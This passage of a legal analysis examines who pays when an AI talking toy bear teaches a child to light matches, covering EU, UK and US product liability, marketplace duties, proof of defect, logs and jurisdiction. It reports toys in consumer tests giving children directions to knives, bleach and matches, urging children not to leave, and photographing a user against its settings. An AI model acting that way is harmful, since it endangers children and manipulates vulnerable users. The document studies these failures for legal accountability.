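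If the Shenzhen firm has appointed the representative with 5,000 euros in the bank, the marketplace can send the family the representative's name and address and owe nothing more, because Article 8(3) does not require the business to be able to pay. The marketplace will usually have the name on file, because the General Product Safety Regulation requires marketplaces to design their sites so that sellers can enter the EU business responsible for the product's safety. The Digital Services Act also requires all but the smaller platforms to collect traders' details before letting them sell. Fairgrieve and colleagues pointed out that platforms need not ask for proof of liability insurance.

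On route C, with a marketplace as intermediary, the likely results are as follows.

| Who the listing presents as the bear's provider | What the marketplace answers | Is the marketplace liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The Shenzhen firm, clearly | Any answer, or none | No, because the listing misled nobody |
| The marketplace | It names the representative after two weeks | No, although the representative has only 5,000 euros |
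| The marketplace | It names only the Shenzhen firm | Probably, for the full 400,000 euros |
| The marketplace | It names the representative after six weeks | Probably, because otherwise the deadline would mean little |

If the family found the representative's address on the parcel before asking anyone, the marketplace could argue that the rule never applied, because the family could identify a liable business without the marketplace's help. The answer is less clear if the representative has since closed down. A company that no longer exists is hardly "established in the Union". But Article 8(5) mentions liable businesses that "have ceased to exist" as a reason for compensation schemes, which suggests that the claim does not pass to the marketplace.

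On route B, the appointment of a representative already relieves the marketplace of liability as the warehouse operator. If the family tries to treat the marketplace as an intermediary, it can also name the representative. A marketplace therefore has a strong reason to insist that foreign sellers appoint a representative, but no reason under the Directive to check whether the representative could pay compensation.

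The family might still have a negligence claim under national law, and its best evidence would be an earlier warning to the marketplace. The General Product Safety Regulation gives marketplaces three working days to deal with a notice about a dangerous product. If another parent had reported the lesson about matches and the bear had stayed on sale for weeks, the marketplace would struggle to show that it had been careful.

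### How American courts have divided

According to Fairgrieve and colleagues, before 2019 American courts dismissed every product liability suit that consumers brought against Amazon over other sellers' goods. Most did so because Amazon had never owned the goods, and many added that it had too little control over them. Amazon has also relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability as publishers of what other people post. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court held that section 230 does not protect the seller of a defective product, but Amazon still won because it had never owned the headlamp that caught fire.

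The courts' agreement ended later that year with *Oberdorf v. Amazon*. Heather Oberdorf had bought a dog collar from a seller called The Furry Gang, which shipped it directly to her. The collar's ring broke, and the retractable leash sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, applied a four-part test from that state's law. It considered whether Amazon was the only business in the chain that Oberdorf could reach, whether liability would encourage safety, whether Amazon was better placed than a buyer to stop dangerous products from circulating, and whether it could spread the cost through its prices. The court decided all four points in her favour and held that Amazon was a seller.

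The full Third Circuit vacated the decision, agreed to rehear the case, and then asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court whether Amazon was a seller under state law. The parties settled before that court answered.

California went further in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020). Angela Bolger had bought a replacement laptop battery from a Hong Kong company that traded on the site under another name. Amazon stored the battery, took her payment and sent her the battery in Amazon packaging. The battery exploded months later and burned her badly, and the Hong Kong company never appeared in court. A trial judge ruled for Amazon, but the California Court of Appeal reversed. It held that Amazon had put itself between the seller and the buyer and could use that position to press sellers for safer products. The court said it did not matter whether the law called Amazon a retailer, a distributor or a facilitator.

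*Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) extended the reasoning in *Bolger*, which could have been limited to products stored in Amazon's warehouses. Kisha Loomis bought her son a hoverboard, which caught fire while charging and burned her. The seller had arranged delivery without using Amazon's warehouses, but the California Court of Appeal held that Amazon could still be strictly liable because it handled the payment, controlled communication between the seller and the buyer, and could set conditions for sellers. A Californian family on route C therefore has a good claim against a marketplace that works in the same way.

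The Ohio Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Stiner v. Amazon* (2020). Eighteen-year-old Logan Stiner died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought through the site. The seller, not Amazon, had stored and shipped the powder. Ohio's statute covers anyone who sells or distributes a product or "otherwise participates in the placing of a product in the stream of commerce". The court read this as requiring some control over the product and found that Amazon had none. A family on route B could try to distinguish the case because a marketplace that stores the bear has physical control of it.

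That argument would fail in Texas. In *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021), a 19-month-old girl had swallowed a battery from a remote control that her father bought from a seller in China. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote, as it had Bolger's battery, and the seller did not respond to the family. A federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Amazon was a seller under Texas law. A majority said it was not, because only a business that gives up title to the product at some point in the chain can be a seller, and the Chinese seller had kept title until the sale.

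### Title or control

*Bolger* and *McMillan* involved almost the same business arrangement, but their outcomes differed because the legal tests differ. In Texas, liability depends on ownership of the product. In Ohio, a business must have control over the product to be liable, while in California, control over the sale can be enough.

The title test lets everyone tell in advance who is a seller. It also keeps strict liability away from carriers, payment companies and others who help with a sale without owning the goods. But a marketplace writes the contract that determines who owns the goods, so it can largely decide its own liability. If identical bears from the same shelf injured two families, only the family whose bear came from the marketplace's own stock could hold the marketplace strictly liable.

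A control test matches liability more closely to who could have prevented the injury. Fairgrieve and colleagues listed the signs of control that American courts have used, including rules for sellers, storage, payment processing, and the power to block products or sellers. A marketplace cannot change what a talking toy bear says, but it can refuse to list one until the maker shows how it answers children's questions about fire. But courts may weigh these signs differently, and a marketplace might worry that checking sellers more carefully would give claimants better evidence of its control.

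Even a marketplace that counts as a seller may escape liability under an innocent-seller statute, though the protection varies by state, according to Law360's *Retailers Must Navigate State Innocent-Seller Law Patchwork*. Amazon has voluntarily agreed to cover injuries and property damage from other sellers' products in the United States, but only up to $1,000, which would cover little of the burned child's loss.

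### The order to recall products

While the courts disagreed about damages, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, pursued Amazon over recalls. In 2021, it filed an administrative complaint about goods that other sellers had sold through Fulfilment by Amazon, the company's storage and delivery programme. The goods included carbon monoxide detectors that did not work properly, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards. In July 2024, the commissioners unanimously decided that Amazon was a distributor of these goods under the Consumer Product Safety Act and was responsible for recalling them. A final order in January 2025 covered more than 400,000 products.

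Amazon challenged the order in the federal district court in Maryland and lost. On 24 November 2026, the court granted summary judgment (judgment without a trial) to the Commission and dismissed Amazon's complaint. The CPSC's announcement gives the result but not the judge's reasoning, and Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency's Recall Order* (2026) describes the order as sealed. Amazon told Dow Jones that it had already carried out many of the remedies and was "reviewing our options", according to Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026). Amazon has 60 days to appeal, until late January 2027, because a federal agency is a party.

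The ruling does not make Amazon liable to people whom those products injured. A recall takes a dangerous product out of use and may require the company to warn and refund buyers, but someone with a burned hand still has to seek damages under state law. The federal Act treats a business that holds goods for distribution as a distributor, even if it doesn't own them. A Texas court can accept that and still hold a business strictly liable only if it had title to the product. The order also concerns goods in Amazon's warehouses, so it offers little guidance for a bear that a seller mails from China.

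Recalls can still affect a claim for damages. The federal Act lets an injured person sue a company that knowingly breaks one of the Commission's orders, such as a marketplace that ignores an order to recall the bear. In a negligence case, a recall notice would also be evidence that the marketplace knew of the danger. In the EU, Article 7 of the Directive requires courts to consider a product's recall when deciding whether it was defective.

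### Proposals in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, a marketplace that only arranges the sale is not one of the three kinds of business that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes strictly liable. The Act's rule for suppliers that fail to identify the producer could cover it, but only if arranging a sale counts as supplying the product. When the government asked for evidence in 2021, marketplaces and others opposed giving marketplaces the obligations of traditional distributors for other people's sales. According to Fairgrieve and colleagues, these opponents argued that platforms work in many different ways, that some never hold the goods, and that many are multinational companies that have no UK base or do not explicitly target British consumers.

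The government has since proposed much wider safety duties for marketplaces, in consultations that opened on 31 March 2026. Sheridan (2026) notes in *Tightening the net* that marketplaces would for the first time be among the businesses expected to reduce the risk of harmful products reaching consumers. According to HSF Kramer's *From passive host to proactive gatekeeper*, they would have to prevent, identify and remove dangerous products and verify their sellers. Taylor Wessing's *All change for the UK's product safety regime* (2026) expects that this could include monitoring listings and thoroughly checking sellers and products. Regulators would have wider powers and could use fines and formal undertakings as alternatives to prosecution. HSF Kramer describes the proposals as a response to overseas sellers who leave regulators with no obvious UK business to pursue, while the platform controls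 access to buyers.

A fine for breaching these safety duties would not go to the injured child. But under section 41 of the 1987 Act, a person harmed by a breach of safety regulations can sue for damages without proving negligence. If the new duties fell under that section, a family could sue a marketplace that had failed to remove the bear when the rules required it. Whether the duties do will depend on how ministers write the regulations, since ministers could exclude such claims.

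The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers and so has an interest in the outcome, wants a more direct solution. *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), its response to the consultation, argues that joint and several liability would be the most effective way to regulate marketplaces. Consumers who bought from another seller through a platform would have a statutory right against the platform. APIL also wants every marketplace to appoint a responsible person based in the UK. Under joint and several liability, the burned child's family could recover the full loss from the marketplace even if it had identified the Shenzhen firm on the first day.

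The Law Commission's proposal to make marketplaces liable under the 1987 Act also deals directly with compensation, but how much a family would gain depends on the conditions Parliament attaches. If Parliament copied the EU's conditions, a marketplace could avoid liability by labelling its listings clearly or by naming a representative that has no money.

Political pressure for change is growing. In *It's time to finally stop unsafe products being sold online*, an October 2026 article for the consumer group Which?, Walsh called for new laws because marketplaces had consistently failed to keep dangerous products off sale. Ingham (2026) reported in *MPs press Amazon and TikTok to send witnesses to online marketplaces hearing* that a few days later Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, was asking the two companies to send representatives to a hearing on online marketplaces on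 3 November.

### Other ways to decide when a marketplace pays

The options that Fairgrieve and colleagues collected would have quite different results for the bear. One of them, Christoph Busch, has proposed making a platform liable if it controls the transaction. He compares this to the Court of Justice's approach to the ride-hailing company Uber, where the court considered whether the platform had decisive influence over the conditions of the service. Courts could look at who sets the price, takes the payment and delivers the goods. Busch thinks a platform has much more control when it also runs the warehouse, so his test would help a family on route B more than one on route C.

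Erdem Büyüksagis, another co-author, would use existing national law. He argues that a marketplace deeply involved in making sales could be vicariously liable without doing anything wrong itself, roughly as an employer is liable for its staff. He adds that in some countries a marketplace may already share the seller's contractual liability if it collects the buyer's money and passes it on before delivery. A contract claim may be less useful to an injured child, because the child did not buy the bear.

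The consumer organisation BEUC proposed making a marketplace liable if it met any one of several conditions. Some resemble the present rule, such as failing to identify the producer in time. But BEUC would also make the marketplace liable if it had clear evidence that a product broke the rules, if it had a predominant influence over the transaction, or if the producer was known but did nothing to remedy the harm. The last condition would close the gap in the bear case, because even if the marketplace named the Shenzhen firm and its representative, it would have to compensate the child if neither of them did.

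Wider liability could also change which marketplaces survive. If offering storage and delivery made a platform liable, a small platform might stop offering them, while Amazon could absorb the cost. California's legislature considered but did not pass two bills that would have made marketplaces strictly liable. Amazon at first opposed the legislation but supported it after a revision extended it to other online retailers. Etsy's chief executive warned that it "could be crushing to smaller e-commerce players". *Platform Liability, Product Safety and Optimal Pricing* (Dawid, Kashefi and Muehlheusser, 2026) found in an economic model that platform liability benefits society only when it leads the platform to lower its prices.

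Fairgrieve and colleagues took the competition argument seriously but found little or no evidence for the broader fear that liability would stop platforms from innovating. There is more evidence of a safety problem. In a test they cite, 66 percent of 250 electrical products from online marketplaces did not comply with EU safety rules. Another option in the article is to make liability depend on a platform's size or market power, which could reduce the burden on small platforms. But the child's compensation would then depend on which website the parent used.

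## What counts as a defect in a talking device, and how it is proved

Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to show a defect, whichever business they sue. An engineer can point to a crack in a toy's wheel, but a talking bear can answer a question safely on Monday and dangerously on Tuesday without any visible change. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Duffourc argues that AI components frustrate the traditional assessment of defects because they exhibit "behavior", and the law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but none for products.

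### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 makes this test objective. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, so the strength of the claim does not depend on whether these parents trusted the bear completely or had read about Kumma. The recital also separates safety from quality, so a bear is not defective merely because it gets sums wrong.

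Britain's Consumer Protection Act uses almost the same test. Legal 500's *United Kingdom Product Liability* lists factors that include what people might reasonably be expected to do with the product and when its producer supplied it. The second factor could weaken a British family's claim if a later model update made their bear dangerous, because the Act has no equivalent of the Directive's rule on software that stays within the manufacturer's control.

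Suppose the bear answers safely 999 times in 1,000. The risk to a child depends on what those 1,000 questions were about. If they cover everything a child says to the bear, a child who asks 20 questions a day will hear an unsafe answer about once every 50 days. If they cover only fire, and a child asks ten questions about it a year, one household has about a 1 percent chance each year of hearing an unsafe answer about fire. But 5,000 such bears would give about 50 of those answers every year.

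The defendant will say that nothing is perfectly safe and that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The family will say that parents would not accept a needle in one teddy bear out of a thousand. English judges have disagreed about a similar problem. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, but for a time they had no test. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not anyone could have avoided the infection. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a hip implant that broke, another judge said that a product's benefits and the feasibility of making it safer can be relevant, and the patient lost.

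The bear would probably fail both versions of the test. Patients need blood and hip implants despite the risks, but a toy for six-year-olds loses almost none of its usefulness by refusing to explain how to use matches. A general chatbot for adults with the same error rate would have a much better defence, because its users sometimes need to light a fire.

### Children, warnings and later learning

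The bear's intended users are small children. Under recital 31, a court must consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse, such as "the foreseeable behaviour of certain user groups such as children". Asking a talking bear about fire is hardly misuse, and looking for the matches afterwards is normal behaviour for a six-year-old. Rachel Franz of the children's group Fairplay told NPR that it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here" (Michigan Public, 2025).

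A maker might try to avoid this by stating a higher age. According to Daily Voice, the coalition of child safety groups complained in its November 2026 letter to Amazon and eBay that many listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three while showing age settings of 16 to 18. Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's presentation, which includes the plush fur and the pictures of toddlers as well as the labelling.

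A printed warning would not help the manufacturer much. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. If the box warns that the bear "may sometimes say unsuitable things", parents can prevent the danger only by listening to every conversation, and the child probably can't read the warning. Warnings still matter for dangers that users can manage, such as a cable that has to stay dry. The comments to the American *Restatement (Third)* similarly treat a warning as no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

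The defendant may also blame the parents for leaving matches within reach. Article 13 allows liability to be reduced for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible. A child is not responsible for a parent, so the parents' carelessness should not reduce the child's award. National law may, however, let the business that paid the award recover part of it from the parents.

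Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety. Some toys store what a child has told them and adapt their replies. If weeks of stories about dragons made a toy bear more likely to talk about fire, the maker could not defend itself by arguing that the bear was safe when it was sold.

### The American comparison with a safer design

In many American states, the family would have to show how the maker could have designed a safer bear. Under section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the danger against the alternative's cost and any loss of usefulness.

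Suppose a second filter, which checks each answer before the bear speaks, would cost 50 cents a bear and stop nine in ten unsafe answers. Fitting it to 5,000 bears would cost 2,500 euros. A burn like the one in the bear case costs 400,000 euros, so the filter is worth fitting if there is more than about a 0.7 percent chance that one of those bears would otherwise cause such a burn. The maker could also count drawbacks against the filter, such as slower replies and a bear that refuses to talk about birthday candles.

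Under this test, a rate of 999 safe answers in 1,000 does not by itself show whether the bear is defective. It probably is if a cheap filter would have raised the rate to 9,999 in 10,000. If no filter could have improved the rate, the family would have to argue that nobody should have sold a free-talking bear to small children, an argument American courts are more reluctant to accept.

In California, *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) lets claimants choose between two tests. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that its design caused the injury, in which case the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test would spare the family from working out, without the maker's data, how well a better filter would perform.

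### What independent tests have found

Tests of other toys can help a family show what a talking bear may say and what a safer one would do. PIRG's 2025 survey covered four toys, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. PIRG wrote, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), that the toys' guardrails varied in effectiveness and "at times, can break down entirely". When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving.

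For its 2026 holiday report, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, discussed sex explicitly and helped testers find household hazards. The panda, which costs $120, listed ten places to look for knives. The bunny, marketed for children as young as three, suggested where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo had said in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed" review after PIRG's earlier tests, but PIRG said any fix it had made was insufficient.

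In an American court, Kumma's improvement would be useful evidence against the panda's maker because it suggests that a $99 bear can cut off such conversations. In the EU, Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding the panda defective solely because a better toy exists, but the comparison still helps establish what the public can expect. The tests are limited as evidence because adult researchers steered the conversations, and a dangerous answer does not show how often a toy gives one.

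*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between being right once and being right consistently. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 sets of four close variants, using only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly in trials, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. On the strictest measure, which required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. The weakest of twelve representative models scored 18.6 percent on this measure, although it could solve almost every set at least once.

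The exam did not cover toys or safety, and most of the wrong answers involved pictures, so its percentages don't measure how often a bear will discuss matches. But the results do suggest that an importer's one-hour trial is poor evidence that a bear is safe. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 98 percent of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 72 percent of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on certain questions. If a bear's unsafe answers cluster in the same way, it may often answer one wording of a question about fire unsafely and never another, which would make the child's exact words important evidence.

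### Disclosure and the presumptions

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the family, but the Directive eases it, starting with disclosure. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The hospital records, the bear, the child's account and PIRG's tests of comparable toys might be enough.

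Recital 42 of the European Union's text extends this to documents the defendant must create by compiling what it holds, such as a list of the bear's answers about fire. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to hearings. The defendant can ask for evidence in return, including any chat history in the app on a parent's phone.

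Article 10 tells courts to presume a defect in several situations, although the defendant can always try to rebut the presumption:

- **The defendant fails to disclose.** If the Shenzhen firm has the transcripts and withholds them, the court presumes that the bear was defective. An importer that never had any transcripts has not failed to disclose anything.
- **The product breaks a safety rule.** The rule must be mandatory and intended to protect against the kind of harm the child suffered.
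- **The product obviously malfunctioned.** Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A bear that speaks clearly and answers the question put to it has arguably worked as its maker built it, so a court may not find the malfunction obvious.
- **Proof is excessively difficult.** If the family faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, it need only show that a defect is likely.

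The presumption for excessive difficulty seems the most useful to claimants in a case about the bear. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that it is hard to explain. How much this helps depends on the country. German judges must normally be firmly convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely makes a real difference. The presumption helps less in Ireland, where claimants already win if their case is more likely than not.

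The same presumption can cover causation. Article 10(3) adds another when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. A burn is an expected result of teaching a child to light matches, but recital 47 bases this presumption primarily on similar cases, and there are none yet. The defendant will also point out that children play with matches without any prompting from a toy. The family's case is much stronger if the child copied an unusual step that the bear had described.

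### Safety rules that a talking toy could break

Several EU laws could support the presumption from a broken safety rule, but their dates matter.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Toy Safety Directive of 2009 | Toys must not endanger users in foreseeable use, bearing in mind how children behave | Now, until August 2030 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Products must be safe, including their learning functions, as far as more specific rules leave a risk uncovered | Since December 2024 |
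| AI Act, banned practices | AI must not exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm | Since February 2025 |
| Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | Connected toys must protect networks and personal data | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, testing and logging, if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product | From 2028 |
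| Toy Safety Regulation of 2025 | Safety requirements that also take account of children's mental health | From August 2030 |

The general duties to sell a safe toy fit the bear best, but relying on them is nearly circular, because the family would have to prove the bear unsafe before the court would presume that it was. A specific duty is easier to use. Sheridan notes that the General Product Safety Regulation requires more rigorous risk assessments, so a maker that never considered what its bear might say to a child has probably broken it. The defendant could reply that this is only a rule about paperwork, but the purpose of the assessment is to find dangers before they reach a child. The older toy rules are less helpful because they were written for toys that did not converse. They require makers to analyse chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical, flammability, hygiene and radioactivity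 hazards.

The AI Act's ban would be hard to apply to a bear that merely answered a question, but it might apply to a toy that urged a lonely child to keep talking or dared the child to strike a match. Leaving the EU address off the box also breaks the safety rules, but it would not support the presumption of defect for a burn, because lawmakers did not intend the address requirement to prevent burns.

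Recital 46 also covers products that lack legally required logging. The AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, and a bear's chat model will probably not be one. Until other rules require logging, the family cannot rely on the absence of a log alone.

In Great Britain, breach of a safety regulation can support a separate claim under the 1987 Act. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the government's proposed baseline rules would respond to concerns about digital technologies. Many American courts treat a product as defective if it violates a safety statute aimed at the risk in question. The federal toy standard deals mainly with physical and chemical hazards, but California may soon go much further. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), on the toy blog toynews-online.biz, reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January.

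### The logs on somebody else's server

The best evidence would be a record of what the child asked and what the bear answered, together with the model version, system prompt and filter settings at the time. The bear may store none of this. The Shenzhen firm probably has the prompt and perhaps the transcripts. The model supplier may have traffic logs and should know which model version was running. An importer usually has the packaging, the invoices and a few test certificates.

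Article 9 binds only the defendant, and Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A family that sues only the German importer may therefore never see a transcript, even if the court orders the importer to disclose everything it has. If the importer has a contractual right to obtain records from the Shenzhen firm, the family could argue that those records are "at the defendant's disposal". That argument is reasonable but untested, and it would not help if the firm ignored the importer's request.

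The family could also sue the supplier. If they presented a plausible case against its model, the supplier would have to disclose its own logs or face a presumption that the model was defective. It is less clear whether the supplier's refusal would also count against the importer. Article 10 refers to a failure by "the defendant", which suggests that each defendant answers only for its own failure to disclose.

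Other laws may provide a way around the gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, parents can ask whoever controls their child's data for a copy without suing, and an answer is normally due within a month. But the controller will often be the toymaker, which may not reply. If the supplier is American, section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code lets a federal court order it to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, so a family suing in Hamburg could apply to a court in California. The judge can refuse or narrow the request. The process is easier for an American family, which can generally subpoena the supplier without suing it.

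By the time a family seeks disclosure, the supplier may have deleted its logs. OpenAI, for example, has by default deleted its API abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days, with some exceptions. Under the Directive, a family has three years to start a claim, counted from when it knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. A lawyer should therefore write to the toymaker and the supplier at once, asking them to preserve the records, even if the family has not decided whom to sue.

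Without a transcript, the family's expert could ask the bear the same question again but might get a different answer, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If the bear gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an expert who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of hearing no unsafe answer. To have a 95 percent chance of hearing at least one, the expert would need to ask about 3,000 times. A short test that finds no unsafe answers therefore proves little, whichever side commissioned it.

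The expert may also be testing a different model from the one that spoke to the child. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose questions for their exam in the summer of 2026. Google withdrew the model before they could evaluate it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A bear still set to use the old model would have received answers from the new one. Only the supplier could then rerun the version that spoke to the child, assuming it had kept a copy.

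These problems strengthen the case for presuming a defect because proving one is excessively difficult. Article 10(4) mentions technical complexity "in particular", so missing records may also count as a source of difficulty. The family must still show that a defect is likely, perhaps with only a six-year-old's account, a spent match and evidence that similar toys have failed.

### The Law Commission's presumption and shared risk

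The 1987 Act gives British claimants no equivalent presumptions. The Law Commission says the limited case law suggests "significant evidential hurdles", particularly in complex technical cases. In its October 2026 consultation, it proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. "Exceptional" sounds narrower than the Directive's "excessive". The proposed presumption also concerns only the defect, whereas Article 10(4) can cover causation as well.

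The Directive has no counterpart to the risk-sharing mechanism. One way to share the risk would be to award damages in proportion to the chance that the claim is justified. Suppose the logs are gone and a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the bear was defective. Under the ordinary English rule, the family would get nothing, whereas at 60 percent it would get the full 400,000 euros. A proportionate award would be 160,000 euros at 40 percent and 240,000 euros at 60 percent.

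The House of Lords tried something similar in *Barker v Corus* (2006), where it held employers liable for a worker's asbestos cancer only in proportion to the risk each had created. Parliament restored full liability for that disease within months, because victims were losing compensation whenever an employer had gone out of business. In the bear case, proportional liability would give some compensation to families with weak evidence, but less to those whose evidence is good but not conclusive. It would also make some businesses pay for bears that were never defective. But when nobody can recover the conversation, an all-or-nothing judgment can depend almost entirely on a small child's memory of it.

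### Which harms count

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If the match had also set fire to the living room, the family could claim for the furniture but not for the bear itself. National law decides how far pain and suffering can be compensated.

Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Under Recital 21, a medical professional must certify the damage, which must affect the victim's general state of health and could require therapy. Post-traumatic stress in the burned child would count, but a child upset for an evening by the Alilo bunny's advice on "padded cuffs" has no claim. Much of what campaigners fear from AI toys falls between these two cases. Franz warned of "engendering false trust and friendship" and of toys that displace time with people, and a toy that discourages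 a child from leaving could contribute to both. The Directive provides no compensation for such harm unless a doctor diagnoses an illness and the evidence links it to the toy. The Law Commission has proposed a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm in Britain.

Under Recital 24, a privacy infringement alone does not give rise to product liability. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Ropet robotic pet photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode meant to prevent new photos. A family in the EU would have to bring a complaint about such photos under data protection law.

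### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

Under Article 11(1)(e), a business escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a small importer cannot rely on its own ignorance of language models. Foresight of the danger normally matters only in negligence, as *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* (2009) points out, but this defence makes it partly relevant here too.

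The Shenzhen firm's bear is defective because it will tell small children how to light matches, even though nobody could have predicted the exact sentence it would speak. Researchers have found the same defect in other toys simply by asking them questions. In the hepatitis case, the judge rejected the British version of the defence because doctors knew of the risk, even though they could not tell which bags of blood were infected. PIRG published its first results in November 2025, so a toymaker would now have great difficulty calling the general danger unknown.

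A supplier might have a better chance if its model behaved safely until a child happened on a strange phrase that bypassed every filter in a way no researcher had described. Even then, the defence might not last. Under the Directive, what was known while the product remained within the manufacturer's control also counts, and a connected bear can remain under that control for years. Once somebody publishes the phrase, a maker that leaves its bears online without a fix can no longer rely on the flaw having once been unknown.

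CMS's *Product Liability reform* reports that the Law Commission's terms of reference raised the possibility of amending the British development risks defence. The consultation would keep the existing defences and update them for digital products. In the EU, Article 18 lets member states keep or introduce exceptions to the development risks defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the 1985 directive, so the importer of a bear sold there under the old rules would be liable even for an undiscoverable defect.

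## Suing a foreign firm and collecting the money

The Shenzhen firm is liable for the child's burn on most routes, and the model supplier may be too, but both are abroad. Fairgrieve and colleagues doubted that a claim against a manufacturer on the other side of the world is realistic. To collect, the family needs a court with power over the defendant (jurisdiction), a law that makes the defendant liable, formal delivery of the court papers (service), and a way to enforce the judgment where the defendant keeps its assets. An Ohio court may have jurisdiction over a firm that nobody manages to serve, and a firm that is served can ignore the judgment if no court in its own country will enforce it.

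### Three American cases on distant manufacturers

A state court can hear any claim against a company incorporated or headquartered in the state. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, it can hear a claim against another company only if that company deliberately reached into the state, for instance by selling to its market, and the claim arises out of or relates to those contacts.

In *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that it was unreasonable for California to decide a dispute between a Taiwanese manufacturer and its Japanese component supplier. A motorcycle crash in California had badly injured Gary Zurcher and killed his wife. He blamed the rear tyre and sued Cheng Shin, the Taiwanese maker of its inner tube. Cheng Shin claimed reimbursement from Asahi, which made the tube's valve and sold Cheng Shin at least 100,000 valves a year.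 Zurcher settled, which left the Court with only the dispute between the two companies.

The justices could not agree on whether Asahi had enough contact with California. Four thought knowing where the tubes would end up was not enough, and that Asahi must have done something aimed at California, such as advertising there. Four others thought a regular flow of goods was enough if Asahi knew about it. Justice Stevens, the ninth, would also have considered the volume, value and danger of the components.

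*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) arose after an English company's metal-shearing machine severed four of Robert Nicastro's fingers in New Jersey. The company sold through an American distributor and attended trade shows in other states, but at most four of its machines had reached New Jersey. Six Supreme Court justices held that New Jersey had no jurisdiction over the company. Four of them reasoned that it had targeted the United States but not New Jersey. The other two relied on the lack of regular sales in the state, and left open what should happen when a company "targets the world by selling products from its Web site" or has Amazon fulfill its orders.

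*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) was more favourable to victims. Accidents in Montana and Minnesota had killed one person and seriously injured another, in cars that Ford had first sold in other states. The Court held that Ford could be sued where the accidents happened because it had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states for years. But the Court expressly did not consider internet sales, and it left open whether a retired man in Maine who carves decoys and sells them online could be sued in any state.

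### The bear in Ohio

Suppose the burned child lives in Ohio. If the Shenzhen firm sold its bears to a Californian importer and a few of them reached Ohio shops, the case resembles *Nicastro*, and Ohio's courts would probably have no power over the firm, though the family could still sue the importer. If the firm ships several hundred bears a year to Ohio addresses, *Ford* supports jurisdiction, because the firm serves the Ohio market with the same toy that hurt the child. *Asahi* would not help the firm much, since an injured local child has a far stronger interest in an Ohio trial than Cheng Shin had in a Californian one.

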